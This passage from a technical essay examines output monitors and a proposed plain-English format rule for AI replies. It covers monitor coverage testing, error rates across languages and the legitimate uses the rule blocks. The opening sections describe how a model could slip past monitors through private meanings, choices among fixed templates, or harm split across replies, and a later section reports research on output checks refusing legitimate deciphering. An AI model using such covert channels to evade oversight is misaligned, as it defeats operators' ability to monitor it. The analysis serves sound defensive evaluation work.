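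A literal ban on ciphers is even harder to enforce. Someone with the key can read `Phhw dw qrrq`, which is gibberish to everyone else, and two friends can agree on a hidden meaning for "The kettle is on." Whether a string counts as a cipher therefore depends on what its reader can do with it, and the monitor in Glukhov and colleagues' theorem lacks that information. This makes the ban partly a rule about meaning as well as form. An operator can instead enforce, with some errors, a ban on text that doesn't look like language.

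A rule about format cannot stop a model from giving ordinary words private meanings, and a stricter rule only reduces how much they can convey. The strictest proposal from Glukhov and colleagues is to allow only replies that fit approved templates. An email assistant, for instance, might be able to write only that a named sender requests a meeting on a given date. The operator can vet every template in advance, and the researchers consider it extremely unlikely that a disguised forbidden reply would match one. But the choice of reply can still carry a code unless the model always gives the same one. Choosing between two permitted replies can answer one yes-or-no question, and choosing among 1,024 fixed replies can answer ten, which is about two letters' worth of information.

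Glukhov and colleagues also describe harmful results that a user assembles from several replies, each harmless by itself. Those replies can be ordinary in form, and a rule applied to one reply at a time won't detect the combination.

A format rule can still guarantee that every reply reaching a user is in a permitted form, provided a program enforces the rule exactly. Suppose the people behind the five encoded replies in the invented example from the beginning try again in plain English. The monitor then has about a 95% chance of catching each reply, up from zero. Any who turn to private meanings instead are no easier to catch than before.

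### Whether blocking too much is safe

Amer and colleagues argue that nobody should presume a false alarm is safe, because the blocked reply might have contained a warning or a remedy. Their theorem applies if safety requires a guard to pass every permitted reply whose absence could hurt someone, and nobody can know in advance which replies those are. The guard must then pass all permitted replies while blocking all forbidden ones, and under an undecidable policy no guard can do that if the model can produce every string.

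They concede that this condition is often too strict, since several replies may meet the same need and a guard might need to preserve only one. Their examples of withheld information are hypothetical, and they report no case in which a filter caused such harm.

Most replies blocked by a ban on encodings could be written in plain text instead. A user who can't receive "Meet at noon" in Base64 can receive it in English, and loses nothing unless they need the encoded string itself, as a programmer testing a decoder would. Blocking too much is therefore close to harmless, provided the software lets the model answer again in plain text. If the software ends the conversation instead, the user loses the content as well as the encoding.

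The claim has more force against the language part of the rule. Suppose a carer writes in English and asks for the warnings on a medicine label in Polish, because the patient reads only Polish. If the rule requires an English reply, the patient can't read the safety warnings. This problem is clear without a theorem, but only measurement can show how common such cases are.

The operator may not notice the harm either. Its records will show that the software blocked a reply in Polish, but not what happened to the patient. Amer and colleagues warn that a restriction can suppress the information that would expose its faults, so a lack of criticism is poor evidence that it works well. They recommend that a policy specify which errors it tolerates, at what rate and against which adversary, and who reviews the cases it gets wrong. Reviewers of a format rule would need to examine blocked translations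 separately from blocked encodings, because a plain reply in the user's own language is an adequate substitute for an encoded reply far more often than for a translation.

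## Finding out what the monitor can read

An operator considering a format rule can first test its monitor's coverage, meaning the languages and formats in which the monitor works well enough. Part of the rule may be unnecessary if coverage is wide, but if it is narrow, the monitor may fail some users even when the model replies in their own language.

### One set of replies in many forms

To test a monitor, the operator runs it on plain-English replies that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and records its recall and false positive rate. The operator then rewrites every reply in each language and format of interest and runs the monitor again. The harmless reply "Meet at noon" becomes "Rendez-vous à midi" in the French version and `TWVldCBhdCBub29u` in the Base64 version. The content stays the same, so any change in the two rates should come from the form.

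The threshold has to stay the same too. If a tester picks the best threshold for each language after seeing the results, the figures won't show how the monitor would perform in use. The averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* have a similar problem. The monitor has a strict mode that counts text it labels controversial as unsafe, and a loose mode that counts such text as safe. The averages use whichever mode did better on each test set, which an operator can't know in advance.

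The operator should also test the version it will deploy. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version and a version that reads complete text. In *PGuard*, the complete-text version scored 0.858 on one collection of jailbreaks, and the streaming version of the same size scored 0.804. The Qwen3Guard results by language below come from the complete-text version, so they may overstate how well the streaming version performs.

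Finally, a translation of a training example is not a fair test of the monitor. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on the predecessor of HaloGuard 2.0, describes how the developers avoided this problem by keeping each request, its variants and all its translations together in either the training data or the test data.

### Two error rates and one baseline

HaloGuard 1.0 checks requests and not replies, but its results show why a coverage test needs both error rates. The developers trained it on 46 languages. At first they translated only the harmful examples, and the monitor learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. They then translated harmless examples as well, which helped only partly. These are the results for the smaller of the two models:

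| Language group | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The monitor catches 94% of harmful requests in Indic languages but also blocks more than two-thirds of harmless ones, so its recall alone doesn't show that it covers these languages. A model five times the size still blocks 61% of the harmless requests.

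The choice of English baseline matters as much. The commentary in *HaloGuard 1.0* compares these groups with a 4.3% false positive rate from separate, English-only test sets. The rate for Arabic-script languages is about five times that figure, but about the same as the English rate in the table above. Switching to the table's baseline has the opposite effect on the comparison of missed requests, where every group's miss rate is below the 9.5% from the English-only sets but above the table's 0.3%. Test sets differ in difficulty, so only a baseline from the same set can isolate the effect of language.

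Results for a language group can also rest on very few languages. The table's overall averages match what the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set released with the PolyGuard family of monitors, would give. Hindi is the only Indic language in that set and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. If the figures do come from those 17 languages, they give no evidence about Bengali, Tamil or Vietnamese, although HaloGuard's training data includes all three. The table has no row for the seven African languages in that data.

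Many papers report neither rate separately. They report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on the share of harmful replies in the test set. The hypothetical monitor from the beginning, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, has an F1 of 62% when 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful. On a set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies, the same monitor has an F1 of 94%. A monitor that blocked every reply in the second set would still get 67%. F1 is therefore useful for comparing languages within one test set, but it doesn't show whether a low score comes from missed harm or false alarms.

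### How many replies the test needs

A recall figure from a small sample is only a rough estimate. If a monitor catches a share p of n harmful replies, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 95% recall, 300 harmful replies give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and 30 give about 8. The formula is unreliable when recall is near 0% or 100%. With 30 replies, for example, the top of the range is above 100%. The next table uses Wilson's formula, a standard alternative that keeps ranges between 0% and 100%.

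Suppose an operator calls a form covered only if the whole likely range of recall is above 90% and the whole likely range of the false positive rate is below 3%. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Form of the reply | Harmful replies caught | Likely recall | Harmless replies blocked | Likely false positive rate | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 285 of 300 | 92–97% | 10 of 1,000 | 0.5–1.8% | Yes |
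| Language A | 28 of 30 | 79–98% | 10 of 1,000 | 0.5–1.8% | Unknown |
| Language B | 285 of 300 | 92–97% | 600 of 1,000 | 57–63% | No |
| Base64 | 15 of 300 | 3–8% | 0 of 1,000 | 0–0.4% | No |

In language A, the monitor caught 28 of 30 replies, or 93%, but a monitor with a true recall of only 85% would do at least that well about 15% of the time. If an operator tested 20 languages in which the monitor's true recall was 85%, using 30 replies each and accepting any score of 28 or more, it would wrongly call about three of them covered. With 300 replies per language and the same 93% pass mark, it would almost never make this mistake. Even a perfect score on 30 replies is weak evidence, because a monitor with 90% recall achieves one about 4% of the time.

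Measuring false positive rates takes even larger samples, because operators can tolerate only very low rates. If a monitor blocks 3 of 300 harmless replies, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.9%. But harmless replies are much easier to collect.

Testing the monitor on the same replies in every form makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the monitor catches 285 of 300 replies in English and 276 of 300 in another language, a difference of 3 points. If the replies in the two samples were unrelated, the margin of error on that difference would be about 3.9 points, so the gap could be chance. If they were the same replies, the operator can count how many the monitor caught in only one language. If it caught 12 only in English and 3 only in the other language, the margin is about 2.5 points, and the gap is probably real.

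Published tests often have too few items in the languages people know least about. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge conversations in 10 African languages. Its test set has 435 entries in Swahili but only 74 in Luganda and 39 in Nyanja. A selection of models misjudged 24% of the Swahili entries, 42% of the Luganda ones and 44% of the Nyanja ones. For a single model with those error rates, the margins of error would be about 4, 11 and 16 percentage points. The results therefore suggest that Luganda and Nyanja are both harder than Swahili, but not which of the two is harder.

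### When the translation is at fault

Encoding a harmful reply in Base64 leaves its meaning intact, but translating it may change the meaning enough that it is no longer harmful. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked native speakers to check 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations of requests from a widely used test set called MultiJail. The speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, together 11% of the translations. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car".

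If translation turns a harmful question into a harmless one about warming a car, a monitor that allows it is right, but the test counts a miss. If 12 of 300 harmful items lose their harmful meaning this way, a monitor that catches 95% of the other 288 will have a measured recall of 91%. This four-point error is larger than the sampling margin, and a bigger sample won't reduce it.

Wrong labels in the original English set are common too, but they distort the comparison less because they also affect the English baseline. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate the 315 MultiJail requests, and it rated 45 of them benign or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. The HaloGuard developers reviewed 1,420 of their monitor's apparent errors on English test sets and attributed 51% of them to wrong labels. Among the apparent misses, the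 share was 77%. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. But the developers judged the labels against their own policy and reviewed only the cases that counted against the monitor, so the correction could only improve its score.

Translation software also fails in ways that a casual check can miss. In the HaloGuard project, a model asked to translate a request into Swahili instead refused in Swahili, and the software saved the refusal as a harmless example. Another model repeated itself in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. Automatic checks are least reliable for the languages with the worst translations. One of the project's checkers rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations of harmful requests that a manual review found accurate, so the developers switched it off for Amharic.

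Abdullahi and colleagues used a language model to score the quality of their translations. To choose a cutoff, they had one native speaker each of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo review 20 items, and applied the same cutoff to the other languages. They dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, and kept only 98 of 388 items in Igbo. Filtering like this removes bad translations, but the remaining text may also be simpler than what people write, and so easier for a monitor to read.

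Even good translations differ from text that native speakers wrote. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) presents a small monitor trained on machine translations into a handful of languages. On six machine-translated test sets, its larger version had an average F1 of between 83% and 86% in each of 11 languages that were not in its training data. It scored 57% on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of naturally collected text with region-specific labels. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the subjects and labels also differ. IndicSafe, a set of native text in Indian languages, allows a closer comparison. The monitor scored 82% on the original text and 85% on an English translation of it. This small gap suggests that much of the trouble with Cultural Kaleidoscope came from its content and not from the languages alone.

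An operator could reasonably use translations for most of the test and add a smaller set of native replies in each major language. The translations allow a direct comparison with English, and the native replies show whether the result holds for the way people write in that language.

### Separating the causes of a bad result

Zhang and colleagues tried to work out how much each cause contributes. They studied whether models themselves respond safely to harmful requests, not how well output monitors work, but the method would suit monitors too. They collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial models in 10 languages and fitted this formula:

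P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is the sigmoid function, as in the streaming monitors. The other terms are:

- θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, and δ is its additional strength or weakness in the language.
- β is the difficulty of the request in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language for every model and every request.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language.
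- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0.5. In English, where δ, γ and τ are all zero, the model responds safely with probability σ(1.5), or 82%. In a language where δ is −0.5 and γ is 0.3, the probability for a typical request drops to 67%, and a general drop like this points to the language as the cause. If one request also has a τ of 1.5, perhaps because of a bad translation, its probability drops to 31%, which points to a problem with that request.

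The data alone can't fully separate γ from τ, because a language that is hard in general looks much like one in which many individual requests are hard. The estimates therefore depend partly on the team's assumption that τ is close to zero for most requests, and especially for 40 that behaved similarly in every language.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. It mattered more at the extremes, where six of the 50 requests with the highest values were severely mistranslated, compared with about two expected by chance. Native speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme values. In 12, they found a concept foreign to the culture or a phrasing that changed how threatening the request seemed. So fixing the translations will remove some of the strangest results but probably won't close a large gap between languages.

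A second finding is that 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, which is a reason not to guess coverage from a language's number of speakers or amount of training text. The Grok models, for example, gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand Bengali doesn't seem to explain the lower rate, because the team checked the Grok responses for incomprehension and found it in only about 2% of cases.

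An operator with one monitor can't fit this formula, because fitting it requires results from many monitors. A rough version is still possible with several unrelated monitors. If they all catch a reply in English and all miss it in Thai, someone who reads Thai should check the translation before the operator attributes the misses to the monitors.

### Requests and replies need separate tests

Good results on requests don't show that a monitor can read replies. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on a competing monitor, lists Qwen3Guard's scores on PolyGuardPrompts in a range of languages. In strict mode, the largest version had an F1 of 86% to 90% on requests, but only 77% to 79% on replies. Part of the gap may come from different proportions of harmful items among the requests and replies, but that less easily explains why the ranking of monitors also changes. In *PGuard*'s comparison on the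 same test set, a PolyGuard model was best on requests, at 87%, and the YuFeng-XGuard model was best on replies, at 79%.

Replies are harder for a monitor to classify than requests because they are usually longer and can discuss a dangerous subject without giving any usable help. HaloGuard 1.0's results are therefore useful for checking requests but don't justify letting a model reply in Spanish or Korean. An operator that uses an exchange classifier should test it on requests and replies together, varying the language of each. The format rule restricts Polish replies to English requests, which are a different case from conversations entirely in Polish.

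### Listed languages and measured performance

Vendors often describe coverage as a number of languages. Bansal and Mishra list 8 for Llama Guard 3, 17 for PolyGuard, 29 for DuoGuard and 100 for their own CREST. This number counts the languages in which a developer expects the monitor to work, but doesn't measure how well it works in each. DuoGuard's 29 languages include Italian, but in Bansal and Mishra's tests its average F1 was 61% in Italian, compared with 77% in German and about 73% in English.

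Microsoft says it trained and tested its Azure filters on eight languages, and it includes a warning about the others. This is more informative than a bare count of languages because it shows operators where they most need to run their own tests. Even for those eight languages, an operator still has to measure the false positive and false negative rates at its chosen threshold and on the kind of replies its model writes.

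CREST claims to cover 100 languages but was trained on only 13. Its developers sorted the languages into eight clusters, according to how similarly an existing multilingual model represented them, and chose training languages from across the clusters, so that training in Hindi, for example, should also help with Marathi. The results partly support this approach. In the 11 untrained languages tested, the larger version's F1 scores were at most 4 points below its 86.3% in English. These scores give an operator some reason to expect reasonable performance in a related language, but F1 alone doesn't show how many harmless replies the monitor would block.

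*OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on a platform for running monitors, gives F1 scores by language for replies in particular:

| Monitor | English | Spanish | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters, strict | 78.4% | 77.6% | 76.9% | 77.2% |
| NemoGuard | 76.9% | 72.0% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| WildGuard | 74.5% | 71.7% | 68.0% | 44.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7% | 67.2% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
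| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4% | 55.3% | 49.6% | 46.8% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard score similarly in English but differ by 33 points in Arabic, and an operator would miss this gap by comparing only English scores. Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor in every language compared, so the operator has to repeat the test for each new version.

Qwen3Guard's steady scores might suggest that it copes with any language. The African results from Abdullahi and colleagues show otherwise. They started with questions that 155 experts, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, had written in six African countries. For each question, a language model wrote a policy of five to eight rules, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and another that broke them. The team then translated the rules and conversations and asked 15 models to tell the two kinds of conversation apart.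 These are some of the F1 scores:

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard | 36.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| PolyGuard | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| CultureGuard | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
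| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |

Some of the low scores are due to the task rather than the language. The first four models use fixed definitions of harm and weren't built to apply new rules, which is probably why several did badly even in English. But the drop from the first column to the others is mainly due to language, and partly to translation errors. Larger models didn't always do better, since the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did far worse than the smaller one when everything was in an African language.

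PolyGuard scored poorly in every column, but its score didn't drop from English, so a test that only looks for a drop would miss the problem. An operator also needs a minimum standard, which the ranges in the earlier example provide.

### Testing enciphered text

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested whether five models from 2024 could recover harmless passages, harmful requests and the openings of harmful replies that had been enciphered in nine ways. The best model could decipher three simple, well-known methods almost perfectly and the other six hardly at all. Maskey and colleagues concluded that models can read the methods that are common in their training data. Newer models can probably read more, so an operator should first find out which formats its own model can write legibly and then test the monitor on those.

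The team next added safeguards to one of the models, GPT-4o, and repeated the test with four simple methods. The table shows how often the model still recovered the text exactly. The averages include one method that GPT-4o couldn't read at all, which lowers every figure.

| Safeguard | Harmless passages | Harmful requests | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Filter for improbable text, on the input | 26% | 23% | 24% |
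| Llama Guard, on the input | 48% | 41% | 48% |
| Llama Guard, on the output | 49% | 5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o checks its own output | 48% | 6% | 2% |

Neither input check in the table could tell harmful enciphered text from harmless. Llama Guard let nearly everything through. The filter for improbable text acted as a crude format rule, blocking almost all text written with two of the methods, whatever its content, and none written with a third.

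The two output checks stopped most of the harmful text and none of the harmless passages. This is encouraging for a format rule, because the model's output in these tests was the deciphered text, in plain English. An output monitor can catch harm in a readable reply even when it can't read the request. The experiment didn't measure how well the same monitors read an enciphered reply.

Maskey and colleagues nevertheless criticise the output checks for refusing too much. The checks blocked most outputs that deciphered a harmful question. They regard this deciphering as a legitimate task, since the output doesn't answer the question. Some operators would be happy to block such outputs, but a company whose customers analyse intercepted messages would not, and it should label them harmless in its test set.

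An operator that runs its own tests with encoded replies needs to include many harmless ones. If a monitor flags 95% of harmful Base64 replies but also flags 90% of harmless ones, it is mostly reacting to the encoding. The HaloGuard developers tried to prevent this in training by applying the same encodings to harmful and harmless requests, so that the encoding did not predict the label.

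## Legitimate uses that the rule blocks

Both the harmless encoded replies in a test set and any estimate of how a format rule affects legitimate users should reflect what people actually ask for. Programmers, security analysts and teachers make most of the requests for encoded text, and they can often get the same result another way. The ban on other languages affects a larger and more varied group with fewer alternatives.

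### Encoded text and text that resembles it

The table gives one request for each use, with the best reply a model could give under the rule.

| Use | Request | Reply under the rule | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded image | "Put this icon inside the web page so it works offline." | A page that links to a separate image file | A short script can embed the file |
| Certificate | "Tidy up this server configuration," with a certificate pasted in | The configuration with a gap for the certificate | The user pastes it back |
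| Access token | "Show me a sample login token for my documentation." | The token's contents in plain text | A program can encode them |
| Hash | "Which version of the code introduced this bug?" | The version's date and author | Usually enough |
| Test data | "Give me ten Base64 strings to test my decoder." | Ten plain phrases and a program that encodes them | The user runs the program |
| Debugging | "Why does my link contain `caf%25C3%25A9`?" | An explanation without the corrected link | Usually enough |
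| Suspicious file | "Which encoded strings should we search our mail for?" | The same strings in plain text | Some scanning software can encode them |
| Cryptography lesson | "Write a page of shift-cipher messages for my class." | The method and the plain messages | The teacher enciphers them |
| Puzzle | "Write a treasure-hunt clue in number code." | The clue in English | The user encodes it by hand |
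| Braille | "Which dots spell 'noon' on a label?" | Advice on where to find a Braille chart | A chart or Braille software |
| Morse | "Give me ten words in Morse to practise." | Ten words in English | A Morse training program |
| DNA sequence | "What is the complementary strand of ATGGCC?" | The pairing rule: A with T, C with G | Easy for 6 letters, but 6,000 need software |

A web page that has to work offline may contain its icon in Base64, because the page is text and an icon usually isn't. Certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the right website, are also often stored as a block of Base64. A model rarely has to write such a block itself. More often, the user has pasted in a file that contains one, and the model repeats it while editing another part of the file.

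Leaving a gap in place of the certificate works only if a person reads the reply. Many coding tools write the model's output straight into a file, and a server whose certificate is missing may not start. A tool that changes only the affected lines avoids the problem, because the certificate doesn't have to appear in the reply.

For test data, the workaround can be better than the reply the user asked for. A model can write `base64.b64encode(b"Meet at noon")`, a line of Python code that a monitor can read and that produces `TWVldCBhdCBub29u` when the user runs it. Python does the conversion exactly, whereas a language model may get a character wrong, and a faulty test string can take a programmer an afternoon to track down. But the workaround is little help to someone who doesn't program.

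The model can also explain the faulty link in the table in plain language. Web addresses allow only a limited set of characters, so software writes "é" as `%C3%A9`. If it encodes the address twice, it also turns each percent sign into `%25`. The user needs to know that their program is encoding the address twice, and the model can say so without quoting either version.

The rule applies only to replies, so a security analyst can still paste in an encoded script and ask for a plain English explanation of what it does. An output monitor may still block that explanation, as Maskey and colleagues found, but this would happen without a format rule too.

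A carefully worded rule permits hashes and DNA sequences, because neither is an encoding as defined here, but a check that looks for strange strings of letters may block them. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. A DNA sequence is the standard notation for its subject, not a rewriting of other text. Programmers see hashes constantly because Git, a widely used tool for tracking changes to code, labels every version with one. Git also accepts the first few characters of the hash, which a check is less likely to flag. Someone verifying a download needs the whole hash, but they should get it from the publisher, not from a language model.

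A literal ban on encodings covers Braille and Morse, although few people would call Braille a disguise. "Noon" is ⠝⠕⠕⠝ in Braille and `-. --- --- -.` in Morse. Blind readers with an electronic Braille display usually lose nothing, because their own software converts plain text. The rule is more likely to inconvenience a sighted parent making Braille labels for a blind child's drawers.

The rule affects lessons and puzzles more, because they need text for someone to decipher. A teacher can shift the letters of one sentence by hand in a minute, but pupils need a full page to break a cipher by counting letters, and encoding that much takes a program or a long time by hand.

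### How often people need encoded replies

The large studies of chatbot use don't show how often people ask for encoded text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations into 24 categories, none of which is for encoded text. The closest category is computer programming, at 4.2% of messages.

That figure at least lets us check the invented example from the beginning, in which about 2% of harmless replies contained Base64. On ChatGPT, 2% of replies would be nearly half the number of programming messages of every kind, so the true share on a general chatbot is almost certainly much lower. The number of replies could still be large, because people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If one programming message in a thousand needed an encoded reply, the rule would block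 about 110,000 replies a day.

Usage is different in products for programmers. Chatterji and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 33% of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned programming. They also found that technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in a year, perhaps because programmers had moved to specialised tools. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the ChatGPT figures to September 2026 but leaves out business accounts and the coding product Codex. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent technical uses. The best public figures therefore come from a product where encoded replies are probably rare.

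An operator can estimate how common these uses are by searching a random sample of its past replies for encoded strings and having someone read the matches. If a sample of 10,000 replies contains no encoded strings, the true share of replies with them is probably below 3 in 10,000, by a standard rule that divides 3 by the sample size. The operator should sample its coding tool and its chat service separately, because a combined figure could hide a difference between them.

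### Replies in a language other than the user's

In many of the requests that the rule's language requirement blocks, the user needs text in another language, so a reply in their own language doesn't help.

| Use | Request | Reply under the rule | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | "Put this note to my landlord into Portuguese." | A clearer note in English | A translation service |
| Language lesson | "Teach me to order coffee in Italian." | Advice on Italian cafés, in English | A phrasebook |
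| Letter to a foreign office | A Romanian worker asks, in Romanian, for a letter to a German tax office | A letter in Romanian | A translation service or a helper |
| Interpreting | A nurse speaks English and a patient speaks Vietnamese | Each speaker's words in the language they just used | None in the same chatbot |
| Quotation | "How does Dante's *Inferno* begin in Italian?" | The line in English | A library or a web search |
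| Code-switching | A student mixes English and Spanish | A reply in one of them | Often acceptable as it is |
| Romanised writing | A Hindi speaker writes "kal dopahar ko milte hain" ("let's meet tomorrow at midday") | Hindi in its usual script, or English | Asking in English, for those who can |

The rule would make some products pointless. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Translate in January 2026. Slator's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Translate* lists signs, menus, conversations and travel phrases among its uses, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the product's page also mentions students learning a language. An interpreter has to answer each speaker in the other speaker's language, so the rule would block every correct reply.

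Whether the rule blocks quotations and beginners' language lessons depends on how strictly the operator reads it. An English reply that quotes one line of Dante in Italian is arguably still in English. A check on the reply's main language would pass it, but a check on every sentence would block it. The same goes for a lesson that explains ten Italian phrases in English. An advanced student can instead write in Italian and receive the whole lesson in Italian, but a beginner can't.

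The rule also blocks programmers from using a model to translate software into languages the monitor can't read. *Unveiling ChatGPT's Usage in Open Source Projects* (2024) found 12 cases in which contributors had used ChatGPT to adapt a program for other languages, mostly by translating buttons, menus and error messages. It also reports that reviewers sometimes asked whether the contributor knew the target language or had just copied ChatGPT's translation. Their concern was reasonable, because if neither the user nor the monitor can read a translation, nobody checks it before it reaches the people who will rely on it.

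*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examined whether models treat the language of a question as a clue to the country the user lives in. If they do, a person in Germany who asks in Romanian about tax may get advice about Romania's tax system. Such users may look for the wrong agency or overlook a right they have, according to the study, which did not measure how often this leads to harm. A format rule would add to the confusion by also putting the user's letter to the tax office in the wrong language.

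### How common these requests are

Chatterji and colleagues found that writing, which includes editing and translation, fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Translation was the third most common of the five kinds of writing over that period, so it made up at most a third of writing messages, or 8% to 12% of all messages. Its share was probably well below that, because the two less common kinds also account for some of the writing messages. OpenAI's 2026 update sorts messages only into broad topics such as writing, so it doesn't show whether translation has grown.

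The share on Claude seems to be much smaller. Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026) reports that the tasks of translators and interpreters made up 0.71% of usage in January 2026, up from 0.63% in September 2025. Part of the difference is probably because many Claude users are programmers. The two companies also classify usage differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

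A use of ChatGPT that is minor in one country can be the leading one in another, which worldwide averages don't show. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories and grouped the conversations by subject. In Pakistan the largest group was translation between Urdu and English, at 7.2% of conversations. The participants were online workers, two-thirds of them men, and a few heavy users contributed many of the conversations, so the result doesn't describe Pakistan as a whole.

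There are better figures for the languages people write in. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a million conversations people had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. English accounted for 53% of turns, Chinese 13% and Russian 12%, and 68 languages each appeared in more than 100 user messages. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

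None of these figures measures how often someone writes in one language and needs the reply in another, which is the number that matters for the rule. Someone could estimate it from *WildChat*, whose conversations are public, but simply comparing the language of each message with that of its reply would also count replies that were in the wrong language by mistake. The translation figures cover only part of the total, since they may leave out language lessons and many letters. Tutoring of all kinds makes up 10.2% of ChatGPT messages, but the study doesn't break that figure down by school subject.

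### When a person has more than one language

The rule assumes that each user has one language and that the operator can tell which it is, but many people have several. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 university students, mostly from Curaçao and Aruba, where everyday life involves Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole called Papiamentu or Papiamento. The students most often named the Creole as their language with family and friends, Dutch at university and English with AI systems.

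Each student had a five-minute conversation with a chatbot about university life and another about local food and culture. Based on the paper's percentages for each of its two chatbots, 18 of the 42 students switched languages at least once in the first conversation and 22 did in the second. They usually switched between messages and rarely mixed languages within one. English was the most common language in both conversations, but the combined share of the Creole and Spanish rose from 15% of messages in the first to 24% in the second. If a rule had fixed each user's language at the first message, the chatbots would have answered many of these students in a language they had just switched away from.

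The study is also a small test of a more flexible rule. The researchers instructed the chatbot to detect the language of the student's latest message and reply entirely in that language. It sometimes failed. One student wrote in English about eating beans, the chatbot replied in Dutch, and the student continued in Dutch. Another wrote in Papiamentu about hot dogs, got a reply in Spanish, and answered "Speak Papiamentu!" That last message is in English, so if the chatbot had followed the instruction strictly, it would have replied in English instead of the Papiamentu the student wanted.

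Pasted text causes the same confusion more often. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 335 *WildChat* conversations that mixed Korean and English, and found that users stated which language the reply should be in in only 45 of them, about 13%. People expect the model to work it out from the task. If someone pastes in an English article and asks in Korean for a summary, they usually want the summary in Korean. If they paste in an English draft and ask in Korean for corrections, they want the corrected draft in English. The format rule produces the right language for the summary but the wrong one for the draft. Editing is the most common writing task on ChatGPT, so even if only a small share of it involves a foreign text, these failures could be about as common as those for translation.

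Oh and colleagues asked native speakers how they would respond to a reply in the wrong language in tasks of this kind. For more than 90% of the tasks, at least two judges said they would either reject the reply or start naming the language in later requests. Without a format rule, the five models in the study nearly always used the expected language when the request named it, but did so in only 58% to 68% of these tasks when they had to infer it. Under the rule, a model may not reply in another language even when the user asks for it by name.

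The loss is smaller for users who mix languages within a sentence, because they can usually read a reply in either language. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) gave people a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. People generally enjoyed the task when the mixing was predictable, but enjoyed it less and did worse at it when the mixing was random or ungrammatical. A reply in one language may therefore be better than a badly mixed one, and users mainly lose some enjoyment when an operator blocks mixed replies.

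Many Hindi and Urdu speakers type in Latin letters, and some of them speak the language fluently but read its usual script slowly or not at all. Blocking romanised replies would make it harder for these users to read the model's answers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that their language-detection software often assigns romanised Hindi and Urdu to the wrong language, so they recorded only whether each Indian or Pakistani conversation was in English. A rule that relied on similar software could require a reply in a language the user doesn't know.

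### Who bears the cost

An overall rate of blocked replies that looks tolerable can hide a much higher rate among some users. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of an operator's replies go to people who live and work in one language, and that 0.5% of those replies need to be in another. The other 5% go to people who deal daily with offices, employers or relatives in a second language, and 30% of those replies need to be in another language. The rule then blocks about 2% of all replies, but the second group loses replies at 60 times the rate of the first and accounts for about three-quarters of those blocked.

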